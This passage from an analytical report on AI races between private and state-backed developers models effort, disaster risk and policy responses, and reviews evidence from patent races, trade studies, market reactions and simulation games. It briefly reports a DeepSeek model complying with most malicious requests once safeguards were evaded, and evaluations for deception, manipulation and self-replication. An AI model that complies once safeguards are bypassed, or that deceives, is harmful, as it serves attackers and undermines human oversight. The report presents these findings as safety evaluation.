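A state AI laboratory may have more money for safety than an American water utility, but its regulator may be less independent. Towns often struggle to raise water charges, whereas a government that wants a national champion may pay generously for safety staff. The regulators in this study often belonged to a different level of government from the agency they supervised, but a national laboratory's regulator may answer to the same ministers who set the laboratory's targets. Konisky also warned that privatisation brings its own problems, such as less accountability.

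Both studies suggest caution about basing D on population figures. A state-backed developer counts the harm to citizens only if someone with power over the developer loses budget, promotion or office when it is careless.

### What AI laboratories have disclosed

Assessments of AI laboratories do not yet separate the effect of state backing from the effects of nationality, wealth and experience. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, published grades for eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba a D−. DeepSeek had no state shareholder at the time, and Meta and xAI, both private American companies, scored no higher. The grades also depend heavily on what a company publishes, so a secretive company with good practices would score badly.

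Tests of models avoid that problem but have others. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The testers work for a government that considers itself China's rival, but other researchers can check the results because DeepSeek publishes its weights. However, DeepSeek is controlled by its founder, so the results cannot show how state ownership affects safeguards.

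Shanghai AI Laboratory is the better test, since it is a public institution. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The framework sets "red lines" that no system should cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings. In a companion report, the laboratory tested models from several developers for dangers including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception and self-replication. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. It could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biology and chemistry.

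Testing other developers' models and publishing the results benefits people outside the laboratory, which is consistent with a developer that counts those people's losses. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published risk frameworks, so publication doesn't show whether a developer's objective is public or private. The laboratory also chose its own thresholds, as the companies did. If test results led the laboratory to delay or abandon a model that officials wanted, that would be stronger evidence of a large D.

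## Predicting how private rivals respond, and testing the prediction

A government can change its developer's goals, costs and access to foreign technology, and how much weight the developer gives to a disaster. If none of this alters the private developer's own prize or costs, the private developer responds only to its rival's speed. That response is easy to derive in the running example but much harder to check against what real companies have done.

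### Most effort against an equal

Developer 1, the private company, keeps its stake of 100 while the stake of its state-backed rival varies.

| Rival's stake | Private developer's effort | Rival's effort | Total effort | Risk of disaster | Private developer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 4% | 64 |
| 50 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 6.7% | 44.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10% | 25 |
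| 200 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 13.3% | 11.1 |
| 400 | 16 | 64 | 80 | 16% | 4 |

The private developer speeds up as a weaker rival approaches and eases off once the rival outmatches it. To see why, let p be its chance of winning. Total effort equals w1(1 − p), and the private developer's share of that total is p, so

x1 = w1 · p · (1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. A developer far ahead can raise its chance of winning only slightly, and one far behind faces a rival whose effort is so large that another unit of its own effort hardly changes the odds. The private developer therefore spends 16 whether its chance of winning is 80% or 20%.

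State support for a weak developer speeds up both sides. When the state-backed developer's stake doubles from 25 to 50, it adds 7.1 units of effort and the unsubsidised private developer adds 6.2. But when the stake doubles from 200 to 400, the state-backed developer adds 19.6 units and the private developer cuts 6.2, which cancels about a third of the increase.

The response is also weak over a wide range. As the rival's stake rises from 50 to 200, private effort stays between 22.2 and 25, so an analyst with rough spending data would probably see no response. Profit is a poor substitute for effort because it falls from each row of the table to the next, whether the private developer is increasing or reducing its effort.

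These figures assume that a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. If instead the developer that puts in more effort always wins, neither can settle on a fixed level, because the other could beat it by putting in slightly more. Both therefore vary their effort unpredictably. Their average efforts are shown below.

| Rival's stake | Private developer's effort | Total effort | Risk of disaster |
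|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 20% |
| 200 | 25 | 75 | 15% |
| 400 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 12.5% |

The private developer still tries hardest against an equal, but total effort now falls once the state-backed developer has more at stake. The private developer would never spend more than 100 to win 100, so its rival never needs to spend more than 100, however much it values winning. When the rival's stake is 200, the private developer stays out of the race half the time. The rise and fall in private effort is therefore a safer prediction than the claim that more state support always increases total speed, which holds only if luck plays a large enough part in deciding who wins.

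### Laggards that give up, and laggards that keep going

In the running example, a single contest decides the race, whereas real developers can see who is ahead and adjust. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race with many steps and uncertain progress. In its main model, the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows.

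A short race with invented numbers shows why. Two private developers compete, and the first to win two stages gets the prize of 100. Each stage works like the running example.

| Position | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| One developer a stage ahead | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| Level, with one stage left | 25 | 25 | 50 |

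A laggard that wins the next stage only draws level with the leader, where its expected profit is 25. Its stake in that stage is therefore 25, while the leader's is 75, so the laggard almost gives up and the leader can reduce its effort.

If the laggard's government keeps it spending 16.4, as it did at the start, the leader's best response is to raise its effort from 14.1 to 18.7, and total effort nearly doubles to 35.1. So at the point where two private developers would slow down, the private leader goes faster than it did when they were level. Much larger support would instead make the leader slow down. If the laggard spent 60, the leader would cut back to 7.1.

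Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, find that under some conditions even a tiny head start can make rivals give up, unless a follower can leapfrog the leader. A subsidy might therefore end a race if it gives one developer an early lead, but prolong it if paid later to a developer that has fallen behind.

A laggard can also take more risks. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models a race in which the follower tends to choose a riskier line of research over a safer one that takes the same effort on average. For an AI developer, the riskier choice might be an untried method or shorter safety testing, so a laggard that spends less is not necessarily less dangerous.

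People in laboratory experiments behave only partly as these models predict. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the model of Harris and Vickers and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and that the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players made the most effort when they were level. The evidence that close races are intense is therefore mixed. There is less evidence that laggards give up, even without government support that would let them continue.

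### Chinese imports and Western patents

Manufacturing offers much more data on how private companies respond to strong Chinese competitors. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, matched US patents to listed companies and compared industries by how fast Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007. Weak American innovation might itself attract imports, so they used only the part of the growth they could predict from China's exports to eight other rich countries.

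For each percentage point of an industry's US market that Chinese imports gained, companies cut research and development by about 1% and obtained 1.1% to 1.4% fewer patents. Sales, employment and investment shrank roughly in proportion. Patents fell more among companies that had started out less profitable or less capital-intensive, and these companies also patented less relative to their sales. Patenting by universities and government bodies showed no similar decline, which suggests that technological opportunities in those fields had not simply run out.

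Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015), in *Trade Induced Technical Change*, found the opposite in 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007. A 10-percentage-point rise in China's share of an industry's imports was associated with a 3.2% increase in patents at the affected companies. An earlier version also found a 12% increase in research and development spending, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The Impact of Chinese Imports on Innovation, IT, and Productivity* (2011). To check whether imports caused the change, Bloom and colleagues used the removal of textile and clothing quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The quotas came from bargains made decades earlier and varied almost haphazardly, covering 77% of cotton fabric products but only 2% of wool ones. Employment also shifted toward companies with more technology, as those with little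 shrank or closed. Together, these changes accounted for almost 15% of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007.

Autor and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because US industries have wider gaps between strong and weak companies. Competition encourages a company to innovate if a new product would let it escape rivals at its own level, but discourages a company that is too far behind to catch up. Europe's trade with China was also more balanced, so the shock may have been milder there. The difference in method seems a less likely explanation, because when Autor and colleagues applied the quota approach to US companies, they again found fewer patents, though the estimate was less precise.

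The European result may also be wrong. In *Trade Induced Technological Change*, Campbell and Mau (2020) pointed out that average patents per company in Bloom and colleagues' sample fell by 94% both among the companies most exposed to China and among unexposed ones. In a second paper, *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”* (2020), they reported coding errors in an important check of the patent results. A related article on FREE Policy Briefs concludes that Chinese competition probably did not increase European innovation significantly, but calls for more research.

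The American evidence fits the prediction that outmatched private companies ease off, and the European evidence, if it holds up, would fit the prediction that well-matched ones speed up. But imports both strengthen a rival and take away sales. If developer 1's prize in the running example shrank from 100 to 70 while its rival's stayed at 100, developer 1's effort would fall from 25 to 17. A fall in research therefore doesn't show whether a company faced a stronger rival or a smaller prize. Neither study separates Chinese exporters with state support from those without it, and neither concerns a race with a single prize.

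### How investors and US laboratories reacted to Chinese models

Two Chinese releases provide more direct evidence on AI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares how share prices moved around DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
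|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | no listed shares | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no listed shares | −17.1% |

The overall market fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies' shares were hit. DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of what OpenAI charged for its o1-preview model and reported very low training costs, so investors doubted that the industry would need as many chips. Moonshot priced Kimi K3 close to the leading US models. Investors seem to have concluded that another strong supplier had arrived, and they sold shares in the Chinese laboratories that competed with Moonshot most directly. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open models but have large businesses around them, lost little.

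Those losses fit poorly with a model that has one American side and one Chinese side, because the private rivals that investors thought most at risk were Chinese. Taboga does not claim that the releases caused all of these movements. Both releases came during earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Even a measurement that excluded these other influences would show only how investors expected profits to change, and in the running example the private developer's profits fall whether it speeds up or eases off.

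Companies' later actions are better evidence of effort. Spending on AI chips kept growing after R1. Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026, from $44 billion to $82 billion. This is only an indirect measure of how hard US laboratories were racing, since Nvidia has many other customers and companies also need chips to serve users. Demand was also growing very fast, which gave private developers a reason to spend more even without a foreign rival. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models, weekly use rose about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026. The share that went to closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, but their total use still grew nearly fortyfold.

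US companies also published more open models. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3 that December. Google also released open models, called Gemma, but the first came out in early 2024, before R1. Taboga compares these releases to software companies' adoption of open source in the 1990s, when they gave away one layer of a product and earned money from the rest. This strategy changes how a developer competes, but not necessarily how much effort it puts into frontier development.

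Anthropic appeared to react faster to Kimi K3, releasing Claude Opus 5 within days. The new model overtook Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many capability tests. Developers take months to train such a model, so Anthropic must have started long before Kimi K3 came out, which could have affected the release date at most. Some commentators suspect that US laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but Taboga found no public evidence of this.

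The model predicts opposite responses to a rival that is catching up and one that has pulled away, so the distance between the developers matters. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model in June 2026 was Zhipu's GLM-5.2, about five points below the best closed one. Kimi K3 scored 57 when it was released the next month, ranking third overall.

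A single score can understate the gap between developers. Kimi K3 produced text at less than half the speed of the two models ranked above it, and Moonshot soon had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. None of these measurements converts directly into an effective stake, but they suggest that Chinese developers were behind and catching up. If so, the private leaders should have been speeding up, but almost any other account of a booming industry would predict the same.

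Attributing any of this to state backing is even harder. DeepSeek had no state shareholder when it released R1, and Taboga warns against treating a low price or a low training cost as just the result of a subsidy. US laboratories were also racing each other at the time, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved if R1 had come from a company in Paris with no state support. In the running example, the private developer would have behaved the same way, because it responds to its rival's effort, whatever the reason for that effort.

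The textile quotas suggest that a better test would need state support that varied for reasons unrelated to progress in AI, such as computing vouchers that some Chinese cities introduced earlier than others because of their budgets. If the support helped developers of coding models more than developers of video models, an analyst could compare what private rivals then did in the two fields.

### People and language models playing the race

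Because data are lacking, some researchers have people act out the race in simulation games. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams usually play the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn, they divide their research capacity among projects and choose up to two policy actions, some of them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

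Three kinds of race emerged in the games. In some, companies raced each other while governments left them alone. In most, governments competed through companies by funding them, buying from them or partnering with them. In a large minority, states raced each other directly, often after nationalising a company. Players for the Chinese government and its company tended to plan as one team without being told to. Players for US companies wanted favours in return for cooperation and deceived their government more often.

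In quite a few sessions of these games, the side that was behind launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader from completing the most advanced AI in the game, a response that the models of patent races leave out. Theft of models and research secrets was also among the most common events. No team postponed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

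Such games can reveal options that a model has omitted, but they are very weak evidence of how often anyone would use those options. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper from their own recollections. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and most groups had heard of the game by word of mouth. The unity of the Chinese teams may therefore reflect what these players believed about China. DeepSeek reportedly returned to Nvidia chips after officials had encouraged it to use Huawei's, which suggests that real companies and officials are less united.

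Language models are not a reliable substitute for people, although they could play thousands of games at little cost. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in a race where each player repeatedly chooses between slow, safe development and faster, unsafe development. Models sometimes lost track of the position or miscalculated the payoffs even when they could recite the rules well. Changing the required answer format could change their later choices, even though the game was the same. The paper also describes an experiment with human players by Domingos and Han, in which unsafe choices seemed to depend partly on whether a player was ahead or behind. That finding came from exploratory analysis, and the planned comparison between two levels of risk found no clear difference.

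### Results that should make an analyst distrust the model

Any of the following is a reason to doubt a model of a mixed race, or the use somebody is making of it.

- The conclusion about total speed reverses when the faster developer wins for certain instead of winning in proportion to its effort, and nobody has evidence about which rule is closer to the truth.
- The model predicts that a laggard should have given up, but the laggard is still spending heavily. Its government may be covering its losses, or it may want something that the model leaves out.
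- Private spending keeps rising however far the state-backed rival pulls ahead. A growing market, or help from the private developer's own government, is then a more likely cause than the rivalry.
- The private developer appears to respond before the state support began, or sooner than it could have trained a new model.
- The predicted change in private effort is smaller than the error in the spending data, yet the analyst claims to have observed it.
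- The model fits each year's data only if the analyst chooses new stakes every year.
- The analyst attributes a response to state backing, although the model would predict the same response to an equally fast private company.

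## Using the model to judge policies

A policy affects the race in the running example only if it changes a developer's effective stake or the danger of its effort. To judge a policy, a modeller has to identify which of these it changes and for which developer, then work out how the other developer responds. The cases below are policies that developer 1's government could adopt. Developer 1 is a private company with a stake of 100. Developer 2's government values winning at 200 and pays half its developer's costs, which gives that developer an effective stake of 400.

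| Policy | Developer 1's effort | Developer 2's effort | Total effort | Developer 1's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 64 | 80 | 20% | 16% |
| Export control doubles developer 2's cost | 22.2 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 33% | 13.3% |
| Subsidy halves developer 1's cost | 44.4 | 88.9 | 133.3 | 33% | 26.7% |
| Control and subsidy together | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 20% |
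| Subsidy, after which developer 2's government halves its developer's cost again | 32 | 128 | 160 | 20% | 32% |

### Export controls

A ban on selling advanced chips to developer 2 raises its cost of effort. If that cost doubles from 0.5 to 1, developer 2 cuts its effort by 19.6. Developer 1 raises its effort by 6.2 because the race is now closer. Total effort still falls, which lowers the risk.

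Developer 1 speeds up only because developer 2 starts as the favourite and the control brings it closer to developer 1's level. If developer 2 had started as an equal, with a stake of 100, doubling its cost would have slowed both developers and cut the risk from 10% to 6.7%. Chinese developers seem to be some months behind the US frontier, so this case may be the better guide to the real controls.

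A control, like a subsidy, has less effect on a developer that counts the harm from a disaster. If developer 2's government counted a disaster as a loss of 1,000, the control would lower the risk only from 8.9% to 8%.

The example leaves out how developer 2's government responds to the control. Suppose a unit of effort cost 1 before the control and the government paid half. The control raises the full price to 2. If the government still pays half, developer 2 pays 1 and the race slows as in the table. To bring developer 2's cost back to 0.5 per unit, the government would have to pay 1.5 per unit, or 96 in all, up from 32 before the control. A government that wanted only to win would not do this, because the expected payoff to it and its developer together would be 32 instead of 44.4. But if the extra money also helped build a domestic chip industry that the government valued at more than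 12.4, it would pay, and the risk would return to 16%. China's emphasis on self-reliance makes this response likely.

The evidence from 2026 on the controls is mixed. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips and CXMT's stock-market fundraising suggest that domestic suppliers are making progress, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best US models despite the controls. But Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity after that release suggests that chips were still scarce. None of this evidence isolates the effect of US policy, because demand can exceed supply at any company and Chinese officials have also discouraged some purchases from Nvidia.

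A control probably has the most effect in its first years and less as domestic chips improve. It may also have a drawback omitted from the example, because a developer that is short of chips may do less safety testing as well as slow down.

### Answering a subsidy with a subsidy

If developer 1's government instead pays half of its developer's costs, developer 1 gets the same one-in-three chance as under the export control, because the odds depend only on the ratio of the stakes. But the subsidy leads to twice as much total effort and twice the risk as the control, because it raises the smaller stake instead of lowering the larger one.

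Developer 2 speeds up from 64 to 88.9 because it is still the favourite and now faces a stronger challenger. In Spencer and Brander's model of subsidised research, by contrast, the foreign firm cuts back. If developer 2's government responds with a further subsidy, developer 1's chance of winning returns to 20% and the risk is 32%, double what it was before either government acted.

Some people would accept more risk because they think losing the race would be worse. Abiri (2025) argues against this view in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He describes its supporters as believing that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, and he cites OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The people he describes are mostly arguing against regulation, but the same reasoning supports subsidies, since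 deregulation and subsidies both lower a developer's costs.

The example shows how bad defeat would have to be. Let L be the loss that developer 1's government counts if developer 2 wins, and D the loss it counts from a disaster. The subsidy makes defeat 13.3 percentage points less likely and a disaster 10.7 points more likely. It also lowers the country's expected commercial gain by 15.1, after all spending. It is therefore worthwhile if

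L > 113 + 0.8 × D.

A government that counted a disaster as a loss of 1,000 would have to count defeat as a loss of more than 913. This condition is demanding, but a government might think defeat nearly as bad as a disaster if it expected a victorious rival to dominate it permanently, especially if people could recover from the disaster. The condition is easier to meet when an export control is already in force, because the same subsidy then improves the odds more and raises the risk less. The loss from defeat then needs to exceed only 67 + 0.4 × D.

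The case for a subsidy is even stronger if the danger depends on who wins rather than on how fast the developers work. Suppose that developer 1's system would cause a disaster 10% of the time and developer 2's 40%. Raising developer 1's chance of winning from one in five to one in three would then reduce the risk of disaster from 34% to 30%. But each government could justify a subsidy this way by assuming that its own developer is the safer one, and at least one of them would be wrong.

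Abiri replies that leads do not last, pointing out that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead is worth little, L is small and the case for pursuing one is weak. However, many people who fear defeat are thinking of a breakthrough after which nobody could catch up, and thirteen months of test results cannot rule that out.

He also argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation instead of slowing it. Even if regulation slows developers somewhat, removing it may gain little. In the example, if removing regulation cut developer 1's costs by 10%, developer 1's odds would rise from 20% to 21.7% and the risk from 16% to 17.4%, before counting any accidents that oversight would have prevented.

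### Liability, audits and public shareholdings

Liability raises a developer's cost of effort. For example, the prospect of lawsuits might make a developer count a disaster as a loss of 500 instead of zero. The effect on the race depends on who ultimately pays the damages.

| Who pays for a disaster | Developer 1's chance of winning | Total effort | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 80 | 16% |
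| Developer 1 only | 11% | 44.4 | 8.9% |
| Both developers | 27% | 36.4 | 7.3% |
| Both, but developer 2's government covers half of its share | 20% | 40 | 8% |

Liability for developer 1 alone nearly halves the risk, because developer 2 spends less when its rival falls behind. But this reduction depends on developer 2 wanting to save money. If it had orders to keep spending 64, developer 1 would drop out and the risk would be 12.8%. When both developers pay for damages in full, the private developer's odds of winning improve, because expected damages make up much of each developer's cost and developer 2's subsidy gives it less of an advantage.

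Liability is hard to enforce against a foreign state-backed developer. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that a White House task force is considering whether existing liability law can hold AI companies to account. US courts have power over companies with assets and customers in the United States. A Chinese laboratory may have few of either, and its own government could pay the damages or refuse to enforce the judgment.

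An audit lowers the risk if somebody acts on what the auditor finds. If audits halved the danger of each unit of developer 1's effort without affecting anyone's speed, the risk would fall from 16% to 14.4%. The same audits at developer 2 would reduce it to 9.6%, because developer 2 accounts for four fifths of the total effort.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six US technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies mainly on controls and audits. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board reviews the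 audit reports and makes the company fix any problems.

Baker Botts points out that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. On 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported the first deadlines. The companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim to" have the board committees meet by that date.

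A profit-seeking company has some reason to keep such a promise, because an audit that finds problems can frighten customers and investors or help someone who sues. A state-backed developer's auditor and regulator may both answer to the ministry that set the developer's targets. The audit will probably change nothing unless the ministry takes the danger seriously, in which case the ministry could stop a project faster than a company's board would.

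Government shareholdings don't affect speed by themselves. If a government takes a tenth of developer 1's profits and bears a tenth of its costs, the most profitable level of effort stays the same. A government with enough votes could change the developer's goals, however. If it made developer 1 count both a loss L from a foreign victory and a loss D from a disaster, the stake would be

w1 = (100 + L)/(1 + 0.002 × D).

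This equals 100 when D is five times L. Government influence slows the developer if D is more than five times L and speeds it up if D is less. Giving the government's views less weight makes the change smaller but doesn't reverse it. For developer 2, whose government already shapes its goals, additional state shares would probably change little. In either country, a government that owns shares also has a financial reason to regulate gently, since a fine or a ban would lower the value of its shares.

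### When two companies can slow down together

Two developers could also agree to slow down, each holding back because the other does. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability research so that safety research can catch up. Other heads of US AI companies soon supported him. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them.

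In their model, two companies each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, and a company's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a constant speed g, less than one. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The hazard, or risk per unit of time, may rise as the gap widens. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and development itself costs nothing.

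Suppose both companies are level with safety knowledge. They can pace, advancing only as fast as safety does, or race at full speed. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this increase, both prefer to race, and no agreement to pace can last.

A company gives up more by slowing down if its rival races regardless. Its growth falls by (1 − g)α, and its rival's progress reduces its profits whether or not it slows down. If the hazard exceeds this larger amount, a company gains by slowing down, at least briefly, while its rival keeps racing. Pacing is then an equilibrium, but racing forever no longer is. Between the two limits, both outcomes are possible, and each company does what it expects the other to do.

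With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9. (When the hazard varies, they use the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.) Pacing together is worth 0.40 to each company per unit of its initial profit, and racing together is worth 0.345. A company with a small lead gets 0.340 if it waits for its rival to catch up and the rival keeps racing. The companies may therefore be able to stay slow without a contract, as long as each has reason to expect the other to hold back.

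Faster safety progress favours pacing, because a company that paces then gives up less growth. If g is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But when the hazard rises steadily with the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as full-speed development.

Patience also makes pacing more attractive if the hazard rises with the gap, because the worst dangers of a race come late, but it makes no difference if the hazard is constant. A higher hazard makes pacing more attractive too, so a safety measure that makes racing less dangerous can encourage racing.

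The companies have to slow down before capability gets far ahead of safety knowledge. After that, the leader prefers to keep racing, because a pause would have to be long and its existing systems would remain dangerous throughout.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Suppose each company learns of its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, some time after building it. A company can then race unseen during that delay and keep the lead it gains. Between the two limits, pacing may therefore last only if the delay is short enough. Their formula, with the values above and a constant hazard, gives a maximum delay of about 0.2 time units at a hazard of 0.7 and 0.6 at a hazard of 0.9. Above the upper limit, pacing can last however long the delay is.

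Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the delay. The auditors in the White House accord might not, because they report to each company's own board, and that company's rivals may learn nothing.

### If one of the two is state-backed

Most of these results assume two identical, profit-seeking companies. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but do not prove it. One result, for hazards that never exceed the upper limit, allows the two players' payoffs to depend on capability in different ways. If those players start level, they can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each prefers pacing together to racing together at every level of capability they would reach. Each deters the other from racing by threatening to race forever if it does.

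This result is enough to model some state goals, if both players have the same discount rate and a disaster would end both their payoffs. With the private company's values unchanged and the hazard constant at 0.9, a government that gains more from its own capability (α = 3) would not keep the agreement, because it would prefer pacing only at a hazard of 1 or more. A government that is more afraid of its rival's progress (α = 2, β = 1.5) would prefer pacing at any hazard above 0.25. It would accept pacing more readily than the private company, because pacing also holds back its rival.

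In the running example, a bonus for winning and an equal penalty for a foreign victory led to the same effort. But the difference between the two motives could decide whether governments succeed in negotiating a slowdown.

Most other claims about a mixed race go beyond what Fudenberg and Koh derive.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An agreement fails if either developer prefers racing together | Derived for the case just described |
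| A government that counts its citizens' losses paces more readily | A remark about companies that count social losses, extended here to a government |
| Subsidies make an agreement harder to keep | Conjecture, since development in the model has no cost to subsidise |
| A patient government can make up for an impatient company | Conjecture, since both companies have the same discount rate |
| The more secretive developer is more likely to cheat | Conjecture, since both companies have the same delay |

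A government's patience is also hard to judge. The government may plan decades ahead, but its leaders may want a success before the next election or party congress.

### Governments as the players

In the RAND study by Abraham and colleagues, the players are two countries that can each direct their own developers. Each country chooses a baseline programme or an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the greater danger.

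A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration. However large c is, a country won't hold back while its rival accelerates, because it loses c either way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a country may hold back while its rival accelerates, because the danger depends on how far the leader has gone.

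Abraham and colleagues treat the countries as identical and leave unequal payoffs to later work. An extension with invented numbers shows why unequal payoffs matter. Let A be 100, x be 0.3 and c be 10. A country that gets 40 from second place gains 12 by accelerating alone, which is more than c, so it accelerates. A country that gets 60 from second place gains 8, which is less than c, so it would prefer mutual restraint. But once the first country accelerates, the second does too. In this example, if Beijing mainly wants adoption and Washington wants the frontier, the United States would break an agreement first.

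In a repeated version of the model, countries choose between steady development and acceleration in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably far off, provided that steady development is better for the countries in the meantime than mutual acceleration.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in a 2026 preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that pausing can be in a country's own interest, despite the common objection that a country that stops gives the advantage to one that continues. Each country in their model either pauses or races, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory, which they set at 1.

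Suppose second place is worth nothing and the more capable country usually wins. Under the formulas, two equal countries race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6. If the harm is above 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.

The result changes if one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both choose the same policy. The leader then pauses, whatever its rival does, once the cost exceeds about 1.4. The laggard pauses only above 3.6, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Between those figures, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This outcome would be possible over a wider range if a state-backed laggard counted less harm than the leader did. Roussel and colleagues suggest, among other extensions, letting the countries differ in how they view the harm.

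They also argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would make a pause more likely. Much of their evidence comes from open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. More recent signs are less encouraging. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

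Both models treat each country as a single player, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. As with Stafford and Trager's bargain, an agreement works only if each government can make its own developers comply.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI but have announced no limit on how fast anyone may develop it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry gave a similar account, which included a plan for a channel to discuss AI incidents.

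On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In early December it was unclear whether officials had also held the separate session of the dialogue planned for November.

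Exchanging test methods would make a slowdown easier to sustain if it sped up safety research, but it might also make racing less dangerous and so more attractive. An incident channel would do little about hidden capabilities, because a government would learn about a rival's accidents through it but not about the rival's unreleased models.

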